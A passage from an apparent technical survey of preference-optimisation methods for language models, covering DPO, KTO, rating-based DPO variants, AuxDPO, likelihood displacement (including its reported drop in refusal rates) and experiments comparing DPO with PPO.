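Training moves the policy against the gradient, so each step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of the change. It is the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, gives to the wrong choice. This factor starts at 0.5 and is 0.426 for the pair above. If the log-ratios were −1 for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one, it would be 0.574. At a margin of 3 it is about 0.05, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

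Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one of the same two probabilities and lowers the other, but without this weighting. On summarisation and dialogue, the resulting models wrote meaningless text.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −3 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin as +2 and −1. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either. Viano and colleagues cite a series of papers on this effect, known as likelihood displacement.

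The margin can also grow without limit. To model a 90% preference at $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must differ by about 22. For two answers of 100 tokens each, that could make every token of the chosen answer about 12% more likely and every token of the rejected answer about 10% less likely. But most pairs have only one person's judgement, which looks like a 100% preference, and the loss keeps falling as the margin rises. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses a squared error that pulls the difference between the log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference policy, compares the average log-probability per token so that length matters less, and sets a target for how far the chosen answer should lead.

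DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because developers don't have to sample answers during training or train a value network. The memory saving depends on the sizes of the models. At InstructGPT's sizes, removing the reward model and the value network would save only 12 billion of the 362 billion parameters. But since the answers in the dataset do not change, developers can calculate the reference policy's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory, which would leave only the 175-billion-parameter policy.

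### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. They gave GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, the first few words of a film review and trained it to continue the review positively. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to pick the better one in each of the six possible pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, they tracked the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

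DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly. That gap must come from the optimisation, including how well the researchers tuned it, because this version of PPO had no learned reward model whose errors could explain it. The task was easy compared with ordinary requests, since a few positive words can get a high score from a sentiment classifier.

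For summarisation, the researchers used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, and started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. PPO's win rate dropped sharply at higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, while DPO's was more stable. Training only on the chosen summaries hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning, so learning from the rejected ones too appears to have mattered. The researchers also tried the Reddit-trained models on news articles, where DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

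The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic and Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only method that beat those replies without using much computation per reply. It did about as well as, or slightly better than, sampling 128 replies and using a reward model to select the best one.

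This experiment had no working PPO model for comparison. The researchers tried a publicly available one, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained Pythia model. They used the best of 128 replies as a rough substitute for PPO, partly because the two had performed similarly on summarisation. The dialogue result therefore supports DPO, but is only indirect evidence that it matches PPO.

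GPT-4 had judged the summaries and replies, so the researchers compared its judgments with those of about two dozen volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat those PPO produced at temperature 0.

| Method | GPT-4, asked which summary is better | GPT-4, also asked to consider conciseness | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
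| Supervised fine-tuning, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

The wording of GPT-4's instructions changed the winner in the first row. With the simpler question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used the second wording for their main results. People preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgements, with a range of about 52% to 64% from sampling error alone. The true uncertainty is larger because some judgements were of the same pair of summaries. People agreed with one another on only 65% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them.

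These results support the claim that DPO could match or beat PPO on a few tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The largest InstructGPT model was about 30 times that size. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would perform on much larger models, how well it would generalise compared with an explicit reward model, and whether long training would lead to a form of reward hacking. DPO often did less well in later experiments that compared it with PPO and other online methods.

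### KTO for single reactions

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but most products show users only one. A thumbs-down records that the user disliked an answer, but not which answer they would have preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss function for such single ratings. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss usually affects them more than an equal gain.

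Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of an answer, as before. For each labelled answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))\big] & \text{if the answer is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which measures how far the policy has drifted on average. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. The loss is low when a desirable answer's log-ratio is well above $z_0$ or an undesirable answer's log-ratio is well below it.

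With log-ratios of +2 and −1 again, $\beta = 0.1$, both weights at 1 and $z_0 = 1$, a thumbs-up on the first answer gives a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1) = 0.475$, and a thumbs-down on the second gives a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.2) = 0.450$. The answers can come from different prompts and different users. If further training raises the first answer's log-ratio from 2 to 5 and $z_0$ from 1 to 4, that answer's loss stays at 0.475, because the policy has drifted in general and has not become more favourable to that answer in particular.

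Calculating $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling new answers, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Each update treats $z_0$ as a constant, so training does not directly reduce it. It does change how strongly each example influences the policy.

The shape of the KTO loss makes it weight surprising labels differently from DPO. DPO's weight depends on the margin between two answers, while KTO's depends on $\beta(\ell - z_0)$ for a desirable answer and $-\beta(\ell - z_0)$ for an undesirable one. A negative number in the first column below means that the current policy conflicts with the label, with $\ell$ below $z_0$ for a desirable answer or above it for an undesirable one.

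| Margin, or its KTO equivalent | DPO's weight | KTO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When a label strongly conflicts with the policy, DPO makes nearly the largest update it can, while KTO makes almost no update. KTO's small update helps if a user clicked the wrong button, but it is a disadvantage if the label is correct and the example is difficult to learn.

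The two weights also help when one type of reaction is rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of $\lambda_D n_D$ to $\lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. For a product with 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 would put $\lambda_D$ between 2.5 and 3.75. This balances the two types of label, but it does not correct for satisfied and dissatisfied users clicking at different rates on different kinds of answer.

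The recommended weights also weaken KTO's link with psychology, so the case for the method rests mainly on its results. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, a typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO usually worked best when desirable answers counted at least as much as undesirable ones, though its developers suggest the opposite for tasks such as avoiding toxic text. They also replaced the prospect-theory curve with the logistic function because it made training more stable. They say people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

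### How KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models from two families, Pythia and Llama, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They turned each preference pair into two examples by labelling the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those in the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation.

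A simpler test applied PPO's clipped objective to a fixed set of answers, with a reward of +1 for each chosen answer and −1 for each rejected one. This method matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, although it was sensitive to its settings. Below that size, neither a learned reward model nor DPO's direct comparison within pairs seemed essential.

In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

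| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with a DPO-style curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

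KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO in mathematics but 5.3 points lower on the multilingual questions. The last row helps explain the gains. It shows a version that kept the single labels but replaced KTO's curve with $-\log \sigma$, the curve in DPO's loss, so that surprising labels still had a strong effect on training. This removed nearly all of KTO's advantage. On this dataset, the better scores seem to come from ignoring surprising labels rather than from using single labels in place of pairs.

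Human judges found a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers, and hired workers to compare the models' answers with the original ones. KTO's answers beat the originals in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and DPO's did in 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%. KTO still won 63.1% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 when it trained on only one answer for each prompt, which removed 72% of the data.

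To test unbalanced feedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the desirable answers from the training set for Llama-7B and increased $\lambda_D$ to compensate. The KTO model still did better than a DPO model trained on all the pairs. This is encouraging for products that collect far more of one reaction than the other. But the answers were deleted at random, whereas real users choose when to click. Every label also came from a dataset of comparisons or scores, and labelling the chosen answer in a comparison as desirable adds errors because that answer may still be bad. The researchers did not test KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a working product, and they say this is still necessary.

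"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when the feedback consists of single ratings, especially if they are unbalanced. For pairs with little noise and few contradictions, it predicts that DPO will work better, because KTO may ignore hard examples that it needs to learn from. A lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data reduce that risk. For noisy or contradictory pairs, the paper again favours KTO. It suggests that most public preference datasets are of this kind, because the judgements come from many people with different tastes.

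Part of their argument concerns disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving A instead of B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference policy gave B more than 58 times as often as A, the DPO policy would still give B more often. With equal weights, each KTO update pushes the model towards A regardless of the starting odds. This helps if the 40% made mistakes, but if they have different needs, KTO steers the model away from the answer that suits them. The researchers acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

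Other researchers have since used single labels for purposes besides user approval. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual. However, KTO, like DPO, relies on a fixed set of answers. In the experiments in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), online versions of both methods had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions.

### Adding ratings to DPO

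Some datasets have a numerical score for each answer, which gives more information than a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating scores above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, with more weight on extreme scores. For DPO, researchers usually turn the scores into pairs. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which covers models that help people reframe their explanations of events, uses a typical method. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with another language model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

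Once the pair exists, DPO discards the scores. A pair with scores of 9 and 2 has the same effect on training as one with scores of 9 and 8. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes this as giving all the probability to the chosen answer and none to the rejected one, even when the two are almost equally good. One remedy is to use graded comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues extend their model of graded comparisons to DPO by using $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the reward.

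Viano and colleagues use the difference between the two scores, which they call the rating gap. Their main method, Rating DPO (RDPO), adds the ratings to the reward in the original objective and then repeats the DPO derivation. If $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $g$ is the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\right)$$

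The method relies more on the ratings when the setting $\beta_1$ is smaller. For the earlier pair with a margin of 0.3, suppose that $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1. If the two answers have the same rating, the loss is 0.554 and the weight on the update is 0.43, as in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer's rating is 2 points higher, the loss rises to 1.87 and the weight to 0.85, so training separates the answers more strongly. If the chosen answer's rating is 2 points lower, the weight falls to 0.09 and the pair has little effect.

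Ratings help most when one answer is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when the reward difference is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. Using choices alone to distinguish these cases would take very many comparisons, whereas an accurate rating gap gives the reward difference directly. Viano and colleagues bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The known bounds for methods that use only choices grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, and accurate ratings remove this exponential growth.

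A second version, ML-RDPO, adds a separate term to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(g - m)^2}{2V}$$

The new term pulls the margin towards the rating gap. The number $V$ is the assumed variance of the rating errors, so noisier ratings should have a larger $V$ and less influence. Because the terms are separate, developers can omit the second for pairs without ratings. In an experiment with Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

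The researchers tested their methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on two sets of prompts. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. They then made the ratings less accurate by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With $\beta_1 = 0.1$, this barely changed performance. With $\beta_1 = 0.025$, which relies on the ratings four times as heavily, performance fell quickly.

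Their theory guarantees that some value of $\beta_1$ makes RDPO at least as reliable as DPO, however poor the ratings are. But that value depends on the size of the rating errors, which developers do not usually know. Viano and colleagues chose it by trying five values on one model. The ratings in UltraFeedback also came from GPT-4, which applies a more uniform standard than a crowd of users would. Random swaps do not imitate a generous user who gives everything a 9, or a group of users who consistently overrate confident answers. Bansal and colleagues found that human ratings and choices can also conflict for other reasons.

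Both new methods use only the gap between the two ratings, so a pair rated 9 and 8 has the same effect as a pair rated 3 and 2. Training makes the answer rated 8 less likely, though most users would probably have approved of it, and makes the answer rated 3 more likely, though most would probably have rejected it. Viano and colleagues leave using each answer's own rating to future work.

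## A three-answer example in which direct preference optimisation lowers reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer. No language model can do this, because the possible answers vastly outnumber its parameters. Training that changes the probability of one answer therefore also changes the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which this causes DPO to reduce the policy's average reward below its starting value, even though DPO has unlimited data, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and training finds the lowest possible loss.

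### Rewards that the policy cannot express

DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of an answer. Each setting of the policy's parameters therefore corresponds to one set of rewards, and a policy with limited parameters can express only some of the possible sets. If the true rewards are not among them, DPO finds the closest set that the policy can express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it minimises

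$$\sum_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2} N(x, y_1, y_2)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two answers, $P^*$ is the true probability that people prefer $y_1$, and $P_r$ is the probability implied by the policy's rewards. If the policy can express the true rewards, every divergence can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often.

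### The example in full

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely.

| $\theta$ | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
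|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| +0.5 | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.88 |

The average reward is above 2 whenever $\theta$ is negative and below 2 whenever it is positive, so training should lower $\theta$. DPO, however, fits the policy to the differences between rewards, and a policy with one parameter cannot match all three differences at once.

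| Pair | True reward difference | Difference the policy can express | Value of $\theta$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 minus answer 3 | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | $1/\beta$ |
| Answer 2 minus answer 3 | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | $-2/\beta$ |
| Answer 1 minus answer 2 | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | $-0.5/\beta$ |

Only the comparisons between answers 1 and 3 push $\theta$ above zero. Suppose the dataset compares those two answers 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.40$, where the average reward is 1.90. Answer 2 has a probability of 21%, the lowest of the three, although people prefer it to both of the others. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO would reach $\theta = -0.43$ and raise the average reward to 2.17. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO lowers the reward whenever comparisons of answers 1 and 3 make up more than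 about 65% of the data.

Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, because the loss would still be lowest at the same $\theta$. The policy gives the best answer a third of the time at the start, so the problem does not come from the policy rarely producing it. A real dataset could have a similar imbalance if the models that wrote its answers rarely produced the best one.

The standard pipeline can avoid this failure with the same comparisons. A reward model that scores each answer separately can fit all three differences, whatever the counts. Reinforcement learning then searches for the $\theta$ with the highest average reward minus the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the best $\theta$ is about −1.0, which gives an average reward of 2.42.

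### How AuxDPO changes the loss

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number, or offset. If $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the offsets of the chosen and rejected answers, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m + a_c - a_r)$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit all the comparisons by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that keeps the average of $a(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ close to zero. This allows only offsets that, if used as rewards, would not cause reinforcement learning to move the policy from its starting point.

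In the three-answer example, the restriction requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same offset. Offsets of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, together with $\beta\theta = -0.5$, reproduce all three reward differences exactly. With $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO therefore reaches $\theta = -0.5$ and an average reward of 2.20, however often each pair appears. This value of $\theta$ is only about halfway to the best value of −1.0, because AuxDPO's guarantee relies on an approximation that holds when $\beta$ is large and the policy barely moves.

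The researchers tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% on held-out questions with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The researchers also measured how often each model gave the chosen answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data. In one of these, DPO left the smallest model 8% less accurate than before training, while AuxDPO made it 18% more accurate.

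These gains are large, but the experiments did not include PPO or any other method with a separate reward model, so they do not show whether AuxDPO matches the pipeline it is meant to imitate. The experiments tested knowledge and the ranking of fixed answers, and included no human judgments of what the models wrote.

### When the reward model is the weaker part

A reward model also has limited parameters, so the standard pipeline can fail for a similar reason. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out which method does better with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They compared the methods by average true reward after the KL penalty.

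| Can the reward model express the true rewards? | Can the policy express the best distribution? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The methods are equal |
| Yes | No | The reward-model pipeline is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; they are equal if both can express the same rewards |

The example from Gopalan and colleagues belongs in the second row. Shi and colleagues prove that, in that case, using new answers from the current policy cannot always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed for online DPO. When neither model is flexible enough but both can express the same rewards, online DPO can beat both standard DPO and the reward-model pipeline.

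The case that favours DPO also has three answers. Answers 1 and 2 have a reward of 1, and answer 3 has a reward of 0. Suppose the reward model must score answer 3 at the average of the other two scores. If it scores answer 1 above answer 3, it must score answer 2 below answer 3 by the same amount. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same score. Reinforcement learning then has nothing to improve, and a policy that started with equal probabilities keeps an average reward of 0.67. If the policy itself can take any three probabilities, DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives answers 1 and 2 a probability of 42% each, and the average reward rises to 0.84.

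Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas under DPO the probability of each token has to reflect how good the whole answer is likely to be, which depends on everything the reference policy might write next. A small reward model may therefore be adequate where a policy of the same size is not. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, but that does not necessarily put it in the case that favours DPO.

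They tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, using another model's scores as the true reward. With an accurate reward model and half of the policy's layers frozen, reinforcement learning beat online DPO. With a fully trainable policy and a weak reward model, online DPO won. They also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper's sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That explanation is incomplete, because DPO also beat PPO with the true reward.

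### How many comparisons each method needs

The harder function can also make DPO less efficient with limited data. Shi and colleagues studied a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the reward model's estimated reward differences shrinks in proportion to $(k \log d)/n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors.

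The reward model benefits because most features have no effect. DPO loses this advantage because the probability of the first token also depends on the expected reward of the second, which can make almost every feature relevant.

The size of this gap depends on how developers fit the reward model. Achieving an error of about $(k \log d)/n$ requires searching for the few features that matter, which is usually impractical when there are many features. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks like $\sqrt{(k \log d)/n}$. Their lower limit on DPO's error applies once $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and by then the guarantee for the faster method is no better than DPO's. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, ordinary reward models learned people's preferences better than DPO when data was scarce.

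### When the reference policy favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine a problem that can arise even if the policy is flexible enough. Let $q_\pi = \log(\pi(y_c \mid x)/\pi(y_r \mid x))$, which is positive when a policy gives the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. For the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, this quantity is

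$$q_{\pi^*} = q_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)}{\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer the chosen answer, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference policy gives the rejected answer 100 times as often as the chosen one. Then $q_{\text{ref}}$ is −4.61 and the reward adds 4.05, so $q_{\pi^*}$ is −0.55. The optimal policy still gives the rejected answer 1.7 times as often.

DPO and RLHF can have equivalent objectives even if $q_{\pi^*}$ is not positive for every pair, although Yang and colleagues conclude otherwise. They accept in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of $q_{\pi^*}$. If the data recorded 60 choices for one answer and 40 for the other, the DPO loss would also be lowest at −0.55. Whether $q_{\pi^*}$ is positive or negative, the objectives differ when each pair has a single judgement, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes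 more likely relative to the rejected one.

They do identify a practical difficulty: the DPO loss can become small while the policy still favours the rejected answer, because the loss measures improvement over the reference policy. If $q_{\text{ref}}$ is −50 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin has reached 5 by the time the two answers are equally likely. The weight on each update has by then dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so further progress is slow.

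For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, the researchers estimated that 45.5% of pairs in their dataset had a negative or zero $q_{\pi^*}$. This figure is hard to interpret. The average estimated reward difference was only 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean people were almost indifferent between the two answers. The probability of an answer also tends to fall with every extra token, so a chosen answer can have a negative $q_{\text{ref}}$ just because it is long.

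To counter the problem, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which subtracts an extra amount from the DPO margin so that updates stay strong for longer. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers, its win rate after correcting for length was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger when they first trained the reference policy to imitate rejected answers from a fifth of the data. The win rates in that test, which used a different judge, were 27.6% and 17.2%.

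### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can also cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely but the rejected answer's likelihood falls even more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

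Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell on average from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. Displacement therefore does not require long answers or conflicting examples.

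This happens because a language model represents each token as a vector and gives the token a higher score when the model's internal state points in a similar direction. DPO moves the state towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As a made-up example, let the vectors be (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number measures how negative the word is. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the state moves in the direction (−1, 1), which changes the scores in proportion to +3 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which partly offsets the effect.

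For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums. A high score means the model represents the answers similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the chosen answers always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

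Displacement made models less safe in an experiment meant to train them to refuse unsafe requests. The model generated two answers to each request, and refusals were marked as preferable to compliance. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

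| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but held-out prompts showed similar drops. Adding a term that trained the model to imitate the chosen answers prevented the decline. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that made refusal rates fall again.

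### How far the results carry over to large models

None of the experiments by these four groups used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. A larger policy can express more sets of rewards, though no policy can express them all, so the failure in the three-answer example may become less severe as models grow. The theory does not predict how much reward DPO would lose at a given size.

Likelihood displacement is common in models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.99% became even less likely during the second. With a modified loss called SquaredPO, the figure was 10.91%. *ACPO* (2026) describes a milder version in models that process images and text. The chosen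 answers first became more likely and then lost much of that gain, but appear to have stayed above their starting probability.

How much displacement matters depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where many answers can be good. Displacement matters more in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Displacement may not be the only cause of such losses. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding an imitation term largely stopped the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside its training data.

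It is also unclear how much the repairs help in practice. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO averaged 49.8%, and DPOP, which penalises falls in the chosen answer's probability, averaged 53.6%. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. But the study had only five training runs per method, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of four points.

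## Experiments comparing direct preference optimisation with PPO and other online methods

The three-answer example proves that DPO can fall short of reinforcement learning, but experiments are needed to show how often this happens with real models and data. Most of the first comparisons changed the reward model, the optimiser and the use of fresh answers at once, and later ones tried to separate their effects.

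### Early comparisons with PPO

In early 2024, DPO models held many of the best scores on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) attributed part of this discrepancy to the settings researchers used for PPO. They trained Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases, and added three changes to PPO one after another. They did the same with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data, where a reward model not used in training scored the answers.

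| Training | Introductory APPS problems solved in five attempts | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% | 0.718 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last change lets the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained, so the KL penalty no longer ties that policy to its starting point. These settings hardly mattered for dialogue. On code, basic PPO cut the solve rate by more than half, and a researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that PPO was harmful.

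With all three changes, PPO beat standard DPO on every task. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The researchers also tried iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. This raised the dialogue score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

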